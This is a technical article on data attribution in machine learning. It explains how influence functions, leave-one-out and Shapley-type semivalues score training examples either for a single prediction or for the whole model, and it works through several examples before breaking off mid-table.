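# Explaining one prediction versus valuing training data for the whole model

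## Explaining one prediction and valuing data for a whole model

Data attribution, a field of machine learning research, gives each training example a score for how much it contributes to what a trained model does. Some researchers use these scores to explain a single prediction. Others use them to measure what each example is worth to the whole model, so that they can pay data suppliers, remove bad examples or decide what to collect next. The same formulas often produce both kinds of score, so it is easy to compute a score for one purpose and then use it for the other.

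Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained a model to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of fish. They took Inception v3, an existing image-recognition network, and retrained only its top layer, using 900 photographs of each animal from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. The model labelled 591 of 600 test photographs correctly. They then chose a fish photograph from those it had labelled correctly and worked out which training photographs had contributed most to that label. Some of the most helpful ones showed dogs. For comparison, they trained a support vector machine, a simpler classifier that in this set-up relies on how close two photographs are pixel by pixel. It also labelled the fish correctly, but different training photographs accounted for the result, as the fish photographs closest to the test photograph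 mostly helped and the dog photographs mostly hurt.

Whoever collected the photographs would instead want to know which ones were worth collecting. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, studied this question using a nearly identical dog-and-fish model with 500 training photographs per class. They added random noise to a tenth of the photographs and computed each photograph's value to the model's overall performance. As the noise grew stronger, the noisy photographs lost value relative to the clean ones. This result doesn't concern any particular test photograph. A training photograph can be valuable to the model overall and still have nothing to do with why the model recognised a particular fish.

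### Notation

Let $D = \{z_1, \dots, z_n\}$ be the training set, where each example $z_i$ is an input with its label. The learning algorithm $A$ is the whole procedure that turns a training subset $S$ into a model $A(S)$. In the dog-and-fish case, the frozen layers are part of $A$ because they stay the same whichever photographs are in $S$. Inception v3's original training images therefore get no score, however much the model depends on them.

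A query, written $v$, is one test input (or one generated output) whose prediction is under study. An output function computes a number from the trained model for that query. The number might be the loss, a penalty that shrinks as the model gives more probability to the right label, or it might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It might also be the margin, which ICLR Blogposts' *Unraveling The Impact of Training Samples* defines as the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any wrong class.

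A utility function assigns a number to every training subset $S$. For one query $v$, it is $u_v(S)$, the output for $v$ after training on $S$. For the whole model, it is $U(S)$, usually the performance of $A(S)$ over a set of queries, such as accuracy on the 600 test photographs. Higher values are always better here, so when the output is a loss, $u_v$ is minus the loss.

In this notation the two questions are:

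- What effect does example $i$ have on $u_v$? The answer is a prediction-specific score.
- What effect does example $i$ have on $U$? The answer is a whole-model value.

The same example can get a different score in each case, even with the same training set and algorithm, because the score measures its effect on a different quantity. Ghorbani and Zou stress that no example has a universal value, because its value depends on the algorithm, the rest of the data and the performance measure. In their illustration, the value of a patient's record should change if a heart disease model has to predict the age at which the disease starts instead of whether it occurs. Switching from overall accuracy to the output for one query is a drastic change of the same kind.

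### Leaving one example out

"Effect" still needs a definition, and the simplest is the leave-one-out effect. Train on all of $D$ and record the utility. Delete example $i$, train again from the remaining data, record the utility again, and subtract:

$$\Delta_i u_v = u_v(D) - u_v(D \setminus \{i\}), \qquad \Delta_i U = U(D) - U(D \setminus \{i\}).$$

Suppose that deleting one dog photograph makes the model mislabel one test fish and changes none of its other 599 answers. With correctness as the output function, the photograph's leave-one-out effect on that fish is 1, the largest possible. Its effect on accuracy is 1/600, or about 0.0017. The numbers are invented, but heavy dependence of one prediction on one training image does occur. Koh and Liang took the 591 correctly labelled test photographs one at a time and tried to flip each label by altering a single training photograph too slightly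 for the eye to notice. They succeeded for 335 of them. (They altered the photographs rather than deleting them, so these are not leave-one-out effects, but the dependence on one image is the same kind of thing.)

Retraining once without example $i$ gives its effect on every query and on $U$, since we can run the new model on any number of test photographs. But doing this for every training photograph of the dog-and-fish model would take 1,800 retrainings, in addition to the original run. This is feasible when only the top layer needs training, but not for a large network.

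### The influence function

The influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Training picks the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $D$. If $z_i$ gets slightly more weight in that average, the minimum moves, and the gradients and curvature at $\hat\theta$ are enough to calculate how far and in which direction. Removing $z_i$ amounts to changing its weight by $-1/n$. With $u_v$ as minus the query's loss, this gives

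$$\Delta_i u_v \approx \frac{1}{n}\, g_v^{\top} H^{-1} g_i .$$

The training gradient $g_i$ is the slope of the loss on $z_i$ with respect to the parameters. It is large for an example the model fits badly and close to zero for one it fits almost perfectly. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, measures that loss's curvature. Multiplying $g_i$ by the inverse of $H$ turns the slope into a shift of the parameters, which is long in directions where the training loss is nearly flat and short where it rises steeply. The query gradient $g_v$ converts that shift into a change in the query's loss, and $1/n$ is the weight of one example among $n$. A positive result means the example helps, because the query's loss would rise without it.

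Comparing gradients without the Hessian can misjudge which training examples help a prediction. Koh and Liang tested this on a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without $H^{-1}$, every training image with the query's label appeared helpful and every image with the other label appeared harmful. With $H^{-1}$, many images of the same digit turned out to be harmful, because they looked so unlike the query that they made the right label less probable. The $H^{-1}$ term takes the most computation, so in practice one approximates $H^{-1} g_v$ once per query and then needs only a dot product for each training example.

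Koh and Liang tested the estimate on logistic regression trained on 55,000 handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one query, the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes. For a small convolutional network that had not finished converging, the correlation over the 100 most influential images was still 0.86, but that network had only 2,616 parameters, and I would not assume the figure holds for large models. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of Data Attribution* that later work found the estimates sensitive to model size and training settings. They also consider it unclear whether the estimate still approximates the leave-one-out effect, or measures something else, once shortcuts are used to make the method practical for large models.

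An influence score can explain one prediction or value an example for the whole model, depending on which gradient is used on the left of the expression. If the gradient of the average loss over all 600 test photographs replaces $g_v$, the expression estimates the leave-one-out effect on $U$, provided that $U$ is minus that average loss. Accuracy cannot be used as $U$ here because it changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Deng and colleagues write the formula for a general target function, which may concern one test sample or an entire test set.

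### Where the two traditions came from

Influence functions come from statistics, where Cook and others used them in the 1970s and 1980s to find data points that unduly affected a fitted model, often in datasets of a few dozen points. Koh and Liang brought them to modern machine learning to answer the question "Why did the system make this prediction?" Earlier methods explained a prediction by how a given model processed the input, while Koh and Liang traced it back to the model's training data.

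In one case, they used such an explanation to find the training examples that most influenced a wrong prediction. They trained a model on the records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data contained 24 children under ten, of whom 3 had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not, so that 3 of the remaining 4 had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients did little to reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the feature marking a patient as a child. But when the researchers scored every training example for its influence on the prediction for one misclassified child, the 4 training children had 30 to 40 times the influence of any other patient. The child who had not returned pushed the prediction in the right direction, and the other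 3 pushed it in the wrong one.

A ranking like this is specific to its query. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applied the method to text, defines the scores in terms of the loss on a particular test input. The same 4 children might have little influence on the prediction for an elderly patient.

Work on data valuation began with the question of how to pay people for their data. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, were building a data market with a large American hospital. Patients would submit parts of their medical records, analysts would pay to train a model on them, and the market needed a rule for dividing the payment among the patients. Ghorbani and Zou asked how to compensate each of 1,000 patients whose records train a classifier for heart disease.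 Both groups chose the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which averages an example's contribution over training subsets of every size. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) credits both groups with pioneering its use for data valuation.

Paying for data by its leave-one-out effect can leave useful contributors unpaid. Suppose two patients supply identical records and the model needs only one copy. Removing either copy alone doesn't change the model's performance, so neither patient gets paid, although the model would perform worse if both withdrew. Ghorbani and Zou say they reject leave-one-out because it violates their conditions for equitable valuation. I think they identify the wrong problem. They list three conditions: an example that never changes the performance gets zero, two interchangeable examples get the same value, and values add up when performance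 scores do. Substituting the definition shows that leave-one-out satisfies all three. It violates a condition listed by Jia and colleagues, that the values of all examples must sum to $U(D)$. That condition matters a great deal for dividing a fixed sum of money, but much less for explaining why a model mislabelled a child.

Ghorbani and Zou wanted to use data values not only for payment but also to decide what data to acquire next. They valued patients in a cancer-prediction dataset, then trained a second model to predict a patient's value from the patient's features and diagnosis. They used this model to rank 2,000 candidates for addition to the training set. Performance improved faster when they added the candidates with the highest predicted value first than when they added candidates at random. This applies the collector's question from the dog-and-fish example to patients who are not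 yet in the data.

Both traditions were applied to data cleaning early on. Ghorbani and Zou looked for mislabelled examples by inspecting those with the lowest Shapley values first, and in their three datasets this found the errors with fewer inspections than leave-one-out did. Koh and Liang had already looked for wrong labels in a set of 4,147 emails after flipping a tenth of the spam labels themselves. They ranked each email by its estimated influence on *its own* loss, so every email served as its own query, and this worked better than checking the emails with the highest loss. The two methods had the same purpose but measured different quantities. A low Shapley value means that an example does little for, or even harms, performance on the test data, whereas a high self-influence means that the model would fit that one email much worse without having trained on it. Wrong labels tend to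 produce both, but a correctly labelled, unusual email presumably also has high self-influence, which is not a reason to remove it.

Formulas for explaining single predictions were also used to value data. Jia and colleagues used influence functions as a shortcut for estimating Shapley values, but without any guarantee on the error. In the same paper, they doubted whether existing ways of ranking training points, including influence functions, were fair enough to serve as values themselves.

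### Valuation and attribution as one term

The vocabulary has merged too, which isn't surprising given this much borrowing. In their chapter on methods that average an example's contribution over training subsets, Deng and colleagues use "data valuation" and "data attribution" interchangeably because they hold that the terms have the same technical meaning. They note that "valuation" is more common in work on these methods, much of which grew out of the wish to compensate data holders.

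The formulas themselves don't distinguish explaining one prediction from valuing data for the whole model, so someone writing software for these methods doesn't need separate terms for the two. Leave-one-out, the influence function and Data Shapley all accept any utility function, whether $U$ or $u_v$. Ghorbani and Zou, who introduced Data Shapley, also define an example's value for predicting a single test point. Even datamodels, which researchers fit by a separate regression for each query, can reproduce one of the valuation formulas when the training subsets follow a suitable distribution.

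Readers of a score do need separate terms, because the shared term doesn't specify which quantity the score explains. For example, the survey's chapter on the data economy classifies work that traces AI-generated music back to copyrighted pieces in the training data as data valuation. Such work usually takes as its utility function the log-likelihood of a given generation, which is how probable the model makes that one output. The same chapter lists accuracy on a validation set as another possible utility. A composer whose piece scores high for a generated track can argue for a share of what that track earns. But the score doesn't measure how much the piece contributed to the rest of the model's output, so it is a poor basis for dividing subscription revenue, even though the survey would call it a data value.

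## How effects on single predictions add up to a value for the whole model

A service that wants to divide subscription revenue among composers needs to know how each training piece affects all the tracks its model generates. It could build a table of effects with one row per training example (a piece) and one column per query (a track). Each entry is a prediction-specific score, such as the example's leave-one-out effect on that query. The column for one track explains that track by ranking the training pieces by their effect on it. The row for one piece lists its effects on all the tracks.

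If the whole model's performance is the average of the outputs for the single queries, the mean of a training example's row exactly equals its value for the whole model. This holds for any learning algorithm.

### Why the mean of a row is the whole-model value

Take $m$ queries and let $U(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_v u_v(S)$ for every training subset $S$. The marginal effect of example $i$ is the change in utility when $i$ joins a subset $S$ that lacks it. Substituting the definition of $U$ gives

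$$U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_v \left[u_v(S \cup \{i\}) - u_v(S)\right].$$

The leave-one-out effect is the case where $S$ contains all the other training data, so for leave-one-out this line is the whole proof. Data Shapley belongs to a wider family, the semivalues, which take a weighted average of an example's marginal effects over many training subsets. The weight $w(S)$ depends only on the size of $S$. Writing $\phi_i$ for any such score,

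$$\phi_i(U) = \sum_{S} w(S)\left[U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)\right] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_v \sum_{S} w(S)\left[u_v(S \cup \{i\}) - u_v(S)\right] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_v \phi_i(u_v).$$

The middle step swaps the order of two finite sums, which works because $w(S)$ is the same for every query. If $U$ weights some queries more than others, the same argument gives a weighted mean of the row.

This is Ghorbani and Zou's fairness condition that values add up when performance scores do. They state it for a sum, which is $m$ times the average, so the ranking of the examples stays the same. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), the group that was building the hospital data market, had a more practical reason to want this condition. In *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, they point out that a model may serve several applications, each with its own utility function. Additivity lets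 one work out everyone's share for each application separately and then add the shares.

The amount of computation needed for the full table depends on the method. With influence functions, one can skip the table, since the gradient of the average loss gives the row means directly. With methods that retrain the model on many subsets, one can evaluate each retrained model on all the queries, so the table needs no further training, only more evaluation records and space to store them. Computing Data Shapley for accuracy by retraining already produces the models that the table requires.

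### A classifier with three training examples

A one-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each query the label of the closest training example. In this example, the training set contains $a$ at position 0 with class 0, $b$ at position 1 with class 1, and $c$ at position 3 with class 0. The two queries are $v_1$ at 0.2, whose true class is 0, and $v_2$ at 1.1, whose true class is 1. The utility for a query is 1 if the classifier labels it correctly and 0 otherwise, and an empty training set scores 0. With all three training examples, $a$ is closest to $v_1$ and $b$ is closest to $v_2$, so the classifier labels both queries correctly.

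Computing Data Shapley directly means evaluating the model on every training subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each example. Jia and colleagues found an exact shortcut for classifiers that consult the $K$ nearest neighbours of a query. Their utility for one query is the number of those neighbours that have the right label, divided by $K$. For $K = 1$ this is simply whether the answer is correct. Sort the $n$ training examples by their distance to the query, and let $r_{(j)}$ be 1 if the $j$-th nearest has the query's true label and 0 if not. The scores then follow one after another, starting from the farthest example:

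$$s_{(n)} = \frac{r_{(n)}}{n}, \qquad s_{(j)} = s_{(j+1)} + \frac{r_{(j)} - r_{(j+1)}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K, j)}{j}.$$

The recursion comes from comparing the $j$-th and $(j+1)$-th nearest examples to the query. Adding one instead of the other to a subset $S$ makes a difference of $(r_{(j)} - r_{(j+1)})/K$ if $S$ contains fewer than $K$ of the $j-1$ closer examples. Otherwise, neither is among the $K$ nearest, so the choice makes no difference.

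The last factor is the probability that $S$ contains fewer than $K$ of the $j-1$ closer examples. When Data Shapley compares two examples, its weights are equivalent to shuffling all the other examples together with a marker and taking $S$ to be the examples ahead of the marker. The marker is equally likely to land in any of $j$ places among the closer examples, and in $\min(K, j)$ of those places fewer than $K$ closer examples are ahead of it, so the probability is $\min(K, j)/j$. Jia and colleagues derive the same factor from an identity for binomial coefficients. The farthest example matters only when $S$ has fewer than $K$ members, which has probability $K/n$. It then adds $r_{(n)}/K$, so its score is $r_{(n)}/n$.

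For $v_1$ the order is $a, b, c$, and the labels of $a$ and $c$ are right. So $c$ gets 1/3, $b$ gets $1/3 - 1/2 = -1/6$, and $a$ gets $-1/6 + 1 = 5/6$. For $v_2$ the order is $b, a, c$, and only $b$ has the right label, so $c$ and $a$ get 0 and $b$ gets 1.

| Training example | Score for $v_1$ | Score for $v_2$ | Row mean (value for accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 5/6 | 0 | 5/12 |
| $b$ | −1/6 | 1 | 5/12 |
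| $c$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |

Each column adds up to 1, the utility of the full training set for that query, and so do the row means.

The score of $b$ is negative only because of the case where $c$ is the sole other training example. The classifier labels $v_1$ correctly with $c$ alone, but $b$ is closer to $v_1$ and has the wrong class, so adding it makes the label wrong. Once $a$ is present, adding $b$ does no harm. Leave-one-out effects, which always keep the other two examples, therefore give a different table, with rows $(1, 0)$ for $a$, $(0, 1)$ for $b$ and $(0, 0)$ for $c$. The row means are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which again equal the leave-one-out effects on accuracy.

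The score of the empty set affects the signs of the values. If it were 1/2 for each query, as if the classifier tossed a coin when it had no data, every entry in the table would fall by 1/6. The order within each column and the tie between $a$ and $b$ would stay the same, but the score of $a$ for $v_2$ would become negative, because a classifier trained on $a$ alone always mislabels $v_2$, while a coin toss is right half the time. Other choices in the utility matter too. Jia and colleagues divide by $K$ even when the subset has fewer than $K$ examples. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, replace this utility with one they consider more natural, and on most datasets the new values were better at finding wrong labels.

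The recursion takes little more than sorting the training examples once per query, and Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on up to ten million examples. To value data for a whole test set, their algorithm computes every training example's score for each query, then averages each example's scores across queries. It therefore also computes the effect of each training example on each prediction. Researchers often apply this method to features from a pretrained neural network. The scores then describe a nearest-neighbour classifier built on those features, and that classifier may respond to its training data differently from the network.

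For most other models, only estimates are available, and a tie or a narrow lead between two estimated values may be sampling noise. In *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression*, Lyu and Peng (2026) compared exact values with random-sampling estimates for a model that gives closer neighbours more weight. They gave random sampling as much computing time as their exact algorithm took. With ten validation queries, the agreement between the two rankings of training examples (Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones) fell from 0.93 with 150 training examples to 0.34 with 100,000.

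### What the mean of a row leaves out

In the example, $a$ and $b$ have the same value, 5/12. But $a$ helps explain why the model labelled $v_1$ correctly, while $b$ makes the correct label less likely, so a list that ranks them equally would mislead someone looking for an explanation. For $v_2$, the explanation is $b$ alone. The last column of the table doesn't show these differences.

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for accuracy on a validation set in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*. Two training examples can have equal values even though they help with different parts of the data, and a method that uses only the values has to treat them as interchangeable. Their remedy starts by giving each validation example its own utility. They don't average the resulting scores, because that would produce ordinary Data Shapley again.

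Effects of opposite sign can also cancel. When $c$ is the only training example, the model gets $v_1$ right and $v_2$ wrong. Adding $b$ reverses both results, so accuracy stays at 1/2 and the marginal effect of $b$ on accuracy is 0. Over all subsets, $b$'s benefit to $v_2$ adds 1/2 to its value, and its harm to $v_1$ subtracts 1/12.

In principle, a score for a single query can also hide cancellation, if a training example helps when added to some subsets and hurts when added to others. Tian and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen when the output is whether the model gets one validation example right, and report that their experiments seldom violated the assumption. If that is typical, most of the cancellation in a whole-model value comes from averaging over queries.

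Averaging also removes information about how concentrated an effect is. Three training examples could each have a row mean of 0.01 over 1,000 queries. The first adds 0.01 to the output for every query. The second adds 1 for ten queries and has no effect on the rest. The third adds 1 for 260 queries and subtracts 1 for 250. The second is a large part of the explanation for ten predictions, while the first barely matters to any. The third matters to more than half of the predictions, and deleting it would improve 250 outputs and worsen 260 others.

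These differences don't matter to someone who only wants to know what happens to average performance, and the mean is the right summary for that purpose. Problems arise when the value is used for something else. Once the table exists, keeping the sum of the positive entries and the sum of the negative ones alongside the mean takes almost no extra computation, and would at least reveal the third case.

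### Performance measures that are not averages over queries

The proof needs $U$ to be an average of the single-query utilities on every training subset. Accuracy and average loss meet this condition, but several common measures that people use to value data do not. One is F1, which *Who's responsible?* (Yona, Ghorbani and Zou, 2021) names alongside accuracy as a metric for this purpose.

F1 combines the share of positive queries that a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. With $TP$ correct positive answers, $FP$ incorrect positive answers and $FN$ missed positives, F1 is $2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)$. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group of queries. To apply both measures to the running example, we count class 1 as positive and treat each query as its own group.

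| Training subset | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | counts as wrong | counts as wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\{a\}$, $\{c\}$ or $\{a,c\}$ | right | wrong | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| $\{b\}$ or $\{b,c\}$ | wrong | right | 1/2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| $\{a,b\}$ or $\{a,b,c\}$ | right | right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Computing Data Shapley from each of the last three columns gives these values:

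| Training example | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 5/12 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| $b$ | 5/12 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| $c$ | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |

Under F1, $a$ and $b$ are no longer tied. $b$ is worth five times as much as $a$, although the classifier gives the same answers as before. No reweighting of the queries makes the single-query scores add up to the values under F1 or worst-group accuracy. $c$ has a value of 0 under both measures, but it has a positive score for $v_1$ and none for $v_2$, so the weight on $v_1$ would have to be 0. Then $a$ would also get 0, but its value is positive under both measures. The scores don't add up because one query's contribution to these measures depends on the other query. Getting $v_1$ right adds 1/3 to F1 if $v_2$ is also right and nothing if $v_2$ is wrong.

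AUC, another measure for classifiers, is the chance that the model scores a random positive query above a random negative one, so it is an average over pairs of queries. If a table had a column for each pair, its row means would be exact values for AUC. But each column would explain why the model ranked one query above another, not why it gave either query its score.

Perplexity, a standard measure for language models, is the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or part of a word). Perplexity doesn't meet the condition, but the average loss does, so the easy fix is to use the average loss. The two measures give different values. If an example lowers the average loss by 0.1, perplexity falls by about 1.9 when it starts at 20 and by about 95 when it starts at 1,000. Models trained on small subsets usually have high perplexity, so those subsets would tend to dominate a Data Shapley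 value computed from perplexity.

With influence functions, single-query effects can still be combined when the measure $U$ is a smooth function of the single-query outputs. By the chain rule, the estimated effect on $U$ is a weighted sum of the row's entries, where each weight is the derivative of $U$ with respect to that query's output, evaluated at the fully trained model. For perplexity, the weights differ only by each query's token count, so the ranking is the same as for average loss per token. This doesn't help with F1 or AUC, which change in jumps.

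A related mistake is to average effects on one measure and read the result as an effect on another. Deng and colleagues list the margin and the negative log-likelihood among the outputs that researchers commonly use for language models. The row mean of a training example's effects on margins is its exact value for the average margin, but not for accuracy. Suppose a training example raises the margin of one query from 5 to 9 and lowers the margin of another from 0.5 to −0.5. The average margin rises by 1.5, but accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, because the first query was already right and the second is now wrong.

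### Changes in performance and changes in predictions

So far, a whole-model value has been a signed change in performance. People also call an example influential when it changes the model's predictions a lot, for better or worse. Deng and colleagues use the size of a score for the strength of the influence and its sign for the direction. Summing the signed scores over queries gives a different result from summing their absolute values. In the running example, the average absolute score is 5/12 for $a$ and 7/12 for $b$, so $b$ has more influence on the model by this measure.

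Linear regression shows the distinction most clearly, because the effect of deleting an example has an exact formula. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs $x_i^\top$, and let $e_i$ be the residual of example $i$, its observed outcome minus the model's prediction for it. Its leverage $h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$ measures how far its input lies from the bulk of the data. Carnegie Mellon University's *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015), a set of lecture notes, gives the change in the coefficients when one deletes example $i$. Multiplying that change by a query's input $x_v$, and taking the prediction with $i$ minus the prediction without it, gives

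$$\hat y_v - \hat y_v^{(-i)} = \frac{x_v^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i \, e_i}{1 - h_i}.$$

This is the leave-one-out effect when the output function is the predicted number. The influence function for squared-error loss gives the same expression without the denominator, so for an example with a leverage of 0.5, it estimates half the true effect.

A training point often raises the prediction at some queries and lowers it at others. In the Carnegie Mellon notes, a line fitted to a cloud of points has a slope of 1.96 and an intercept of −0.017. Adding one point that breaks the pattern changes these to 1.69 and 0.145. The prediction at $x = 0$ rises by 0.16, while the prediction at $x = 5$ falls by about 1.2.

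Squaring the changes before adding them up prevents them from cancelling. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed the measure now known as Cook's distance. With $p$ coefficients and $s^2$ as the regression's estimate of the noise variance, it is

$$D_i = \frac{1}{p s^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\hat y_j - \hat y_j^{(-i)}\right)^2 = \frac{e_i^2}{p s^2}\cdot\frac{h_i}{(1-h_i)^2}.$$

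Here the queries in the table of effects are the training inputs themselves, and $D_i$ is the sum of the squared entries in row $i$, divided by $p s^2$. The second form follows because the squares of $x_j^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$ add up to $h_i$ over all $j$. An example therefore needs both a residual and some leverage to change the predictions much. Cook applied the measure to yearly employment figures for 1947 to 1962. The year 1956 had the largest residual relative to its standard error, but deleting 1951 moved the fitted coefficients furthest.

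Data points can have the same distance for different reasons. Cook gives four hypothetical data points with equal distances but residuals ranging from 1 to 5.2 standard errors. Two could count as outliers in the outcome, and the other two matter because of where their inputs lie.

A low Cook's distance limits how much an example can affect any single prediction. Cook showed that removing example $i$ changes the prediction at any input by at most $\sqrt{p D_i}$ standard errors of that prediction, where $p$ is the number of coefficients and $D_i$ is the example's Cook's distance. In a model with three coefficients, removing an example with a distance of 0.01 therefore shifts no prediction by more than about 0.17 standard errors. The shift can still be sizeable in absolute terms at an input far from the data, where the standard error is large. A whole-model value near zero does not limit the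 effects on single predictions, since it may be the sum of large effects that cancel.

Cook's distance cannot show whether an example helps. Suppose that including an example raises one prediction by 2, from 5 to 7. If the true outcome is 7, the squared error falls from 4 to 0, but if it is 5, the squared error rises from 0 to 4.

The two notions coincide when performance is measured by the total squared error on the training set. Least squares picks the coefficients that minimise this error, so refitting without example $i$ cannot reduce it, and the increase is exactly $p s^2 D_i$, where $D_i$ is the example's Cook's distance. By this measure no example can have a negative value. An outlier that pulls the line towards itself gets a high value, because fitting the outlier counts as good performance. On new queries the same outlier may well make the predictions worse and have a negative value,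 but its Cook's distance is unchanged, because the formula doesn't use the outcomes of those queries.

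## Marginal effects and semivalues, which average over different training subsets

Cook's distance compares the full fit with the fit after one deletion, so all the other data are always present. Data Shapley also measures what an example adds to smaller subsets, down to the empty one. This difference is independent of whether the score concerns one query or many, because choosing which output to measure is separate from choosing which other training examples are present when the example is added. In their survey, Deng and colleagues similarly treat the model behaviour and the measure of influence as separate components, and note that the measures usually work with any target.

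Semivalues settle only which other examples are present, so each of them can score one prediction or the whole model.

### The definition and the weights

For a utility $u$, which may be $u_v$ or $U$, a semivalue gives example $i$ the score

$$\phi_i(u) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} w(|S|)\,\left[u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\right], \qquad \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} \binom{n-1}{s} w(s) = 1.$$

The weights are non-negative, depend only on the size of $S$, and add up to 1 over all subsets. Four choices of weights recur in work on training data:

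| Semivalue | Weight of one subset of size $s$ | Chance $t$ of including each other example |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 if $s = n-1$, otherwise 0 | always 1 |
| Data Shapley | $\dfrac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{s}}$ | uniform between 0 and 1 |
| Data Banzhaf | $\dfrac{1}{2^{n-1}}$ | always 1/2 |
| Beta Shapley | $\dfrac{B(s+\beta,\; n-1-s+\alpha)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$ | random, with mean $\dfrac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$ |

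$B$ is the Beta function, $B(x,y) = \int_0^1 t^{x-1}(1-t)^{y-1}\,dt$. The last column comes from a general form of the weights in Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*. Pick a number $t$ between 0 and 1, then include each of the other examples independently with probability $t$. The weight of a subset is the chance of ending up with exactly that subset. (The average marginal effect uses the same kind of random inclusion.)

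Data Banzhaf gives every subset the same weight, so most of the weight falls on subsets of middling size, which far outnumber small and large ones. For the dog-and-fish model, with its 1,800 photographs, about 95% of the weight falls on subsets that contain between 858 and 941 of the other 1,799 photographs. Data Shapley gives every size the same total weight, so a single subset of three photographs counts for vastly more than a single subset of 900.

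Kwon and Zou (2021) introduced the version with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, in *Beta Shapley*. Setting both to 1 gives Data Shapley. Raising $\alpha$ shifts weight to small subsets, while raising $\beta$ shifts it to large ones and approaches leave-one-out in the limit. Under their favourite setting, Beta(16,1), a subset contains on average only 1/17 of the other data.

### What the axioms mean for one query

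Game theorists derive semivalues from axioms, which are conditions that a fair score should meet. Three of these axioms appeared earlier as Ghorbani and Zou's conditions for equitable valuation, and they take on a more specific meaning when the utility concerns one query.

Kwon and Zou's form of the null player axiom requires that if an example adds the same amount to every subset, its score equals that amount. So a training example that never changes the output for $v$ scores 0 for $v$, even if it changes many other outputs. Symmetry gives equal scores to two examples that are interchangeable for this query. In the three-example classifier, $a$ and $c$ are interchangeable for $v_2$, since neither ever helps to label it correctly, but not for $v_1$.

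Linearity concerns sums of utilities, and it is why the mean of a row in the table of effects equals the whole-model value. It also applies to different outputs for the same query. If the output is the raw score of "fish" minus the raw score of "dog", an example's score for that output is its score for "fish" minus its score for "dog". The same rule does not hold for nonlinear transformations, so scores for the probability of "fish" cannot be computed from scores for its logarithm.

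Li and colleagues also list monotonicity: an example that never lowers the output must not get a negative score. This axiom excludes negative weights.

Efficiency is the axiom that separates Data Shapley from the other semivalues. For one query it reads

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i(u_v) = u_v(D) - u_v(\varnothing),$$

so the scores divide up the difference between the output after training on everything and the output without any training data. When the output is minus the loss, they divide up the fall in the query's loss. When the output is correctness and the empty set scores 0, they add up to 1 for a query that the model gets right and to 0 for one that it gets wrong.

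Individual scores can be large even when they sum to 0. Suppose the three-example classifier receives a third query at position 1.9 whose true class is 0. The closest training example is $b$, so the answer is wrong. Data Shapley gives $b$ a score of −2/3 and gives $a$ and $c$ 1/3 each. These scores explain the mistake sensibly, but nobody could use them to divide a payment because their total is 0.

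The baseline $u_v(\varnothing)$ matters more for a single query than for a whole test set. Kwon and Zou set the utility of the empty set to the performance of the best constant predictor, which for classification gives every input the most common label. Any query with that label therefore has a baseline of 1, and if the trained model also classifies it correctly, the scores of all training examples sum to 0. Some papers write efficiency as a sum equal to $u(D)$, without subtracting the baseline, which implicitly assumes that the empty set has utility 0.

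Without efficiency, the other axioms do not determine the weights. Leave-one-out and Data Banzhaf both meet the three conditions in Ghorbani and Zou's *Data Shapley* (2019), and neither is a constant multiple of the Shapley formula. The paper presents that formula as the only one, up to a constant factor, that meets the three conditions, but uniqueness also requires efficiency. Uniqueness contributed a lot to the method's reputation, and *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* cites it when describing how quickly the method spread after 2019.

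Kwon and Zou argue that machine learning can do without efficiency, the axiom that fixes the total of the scores. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant breaks the axiom but keeps the ranking, and many uses need only the ranking. The total therefore doesn't matter for those uses, but this doesn't establish which weights to prefer, since semivalues with different weights can rank the same examples differently. Dividing a fixed payment still requires a fixed total, and Kwon and Zou prove that only one semivalue satisfies efficiency for every utility.

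### The running example under four sets of weights

To compute any semivalue for $v_1$, first take each example's average marginal effect at each subset size:

| Training example | Joins an empty set | Joins one other example | Joins both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $b$ | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |
| $c$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

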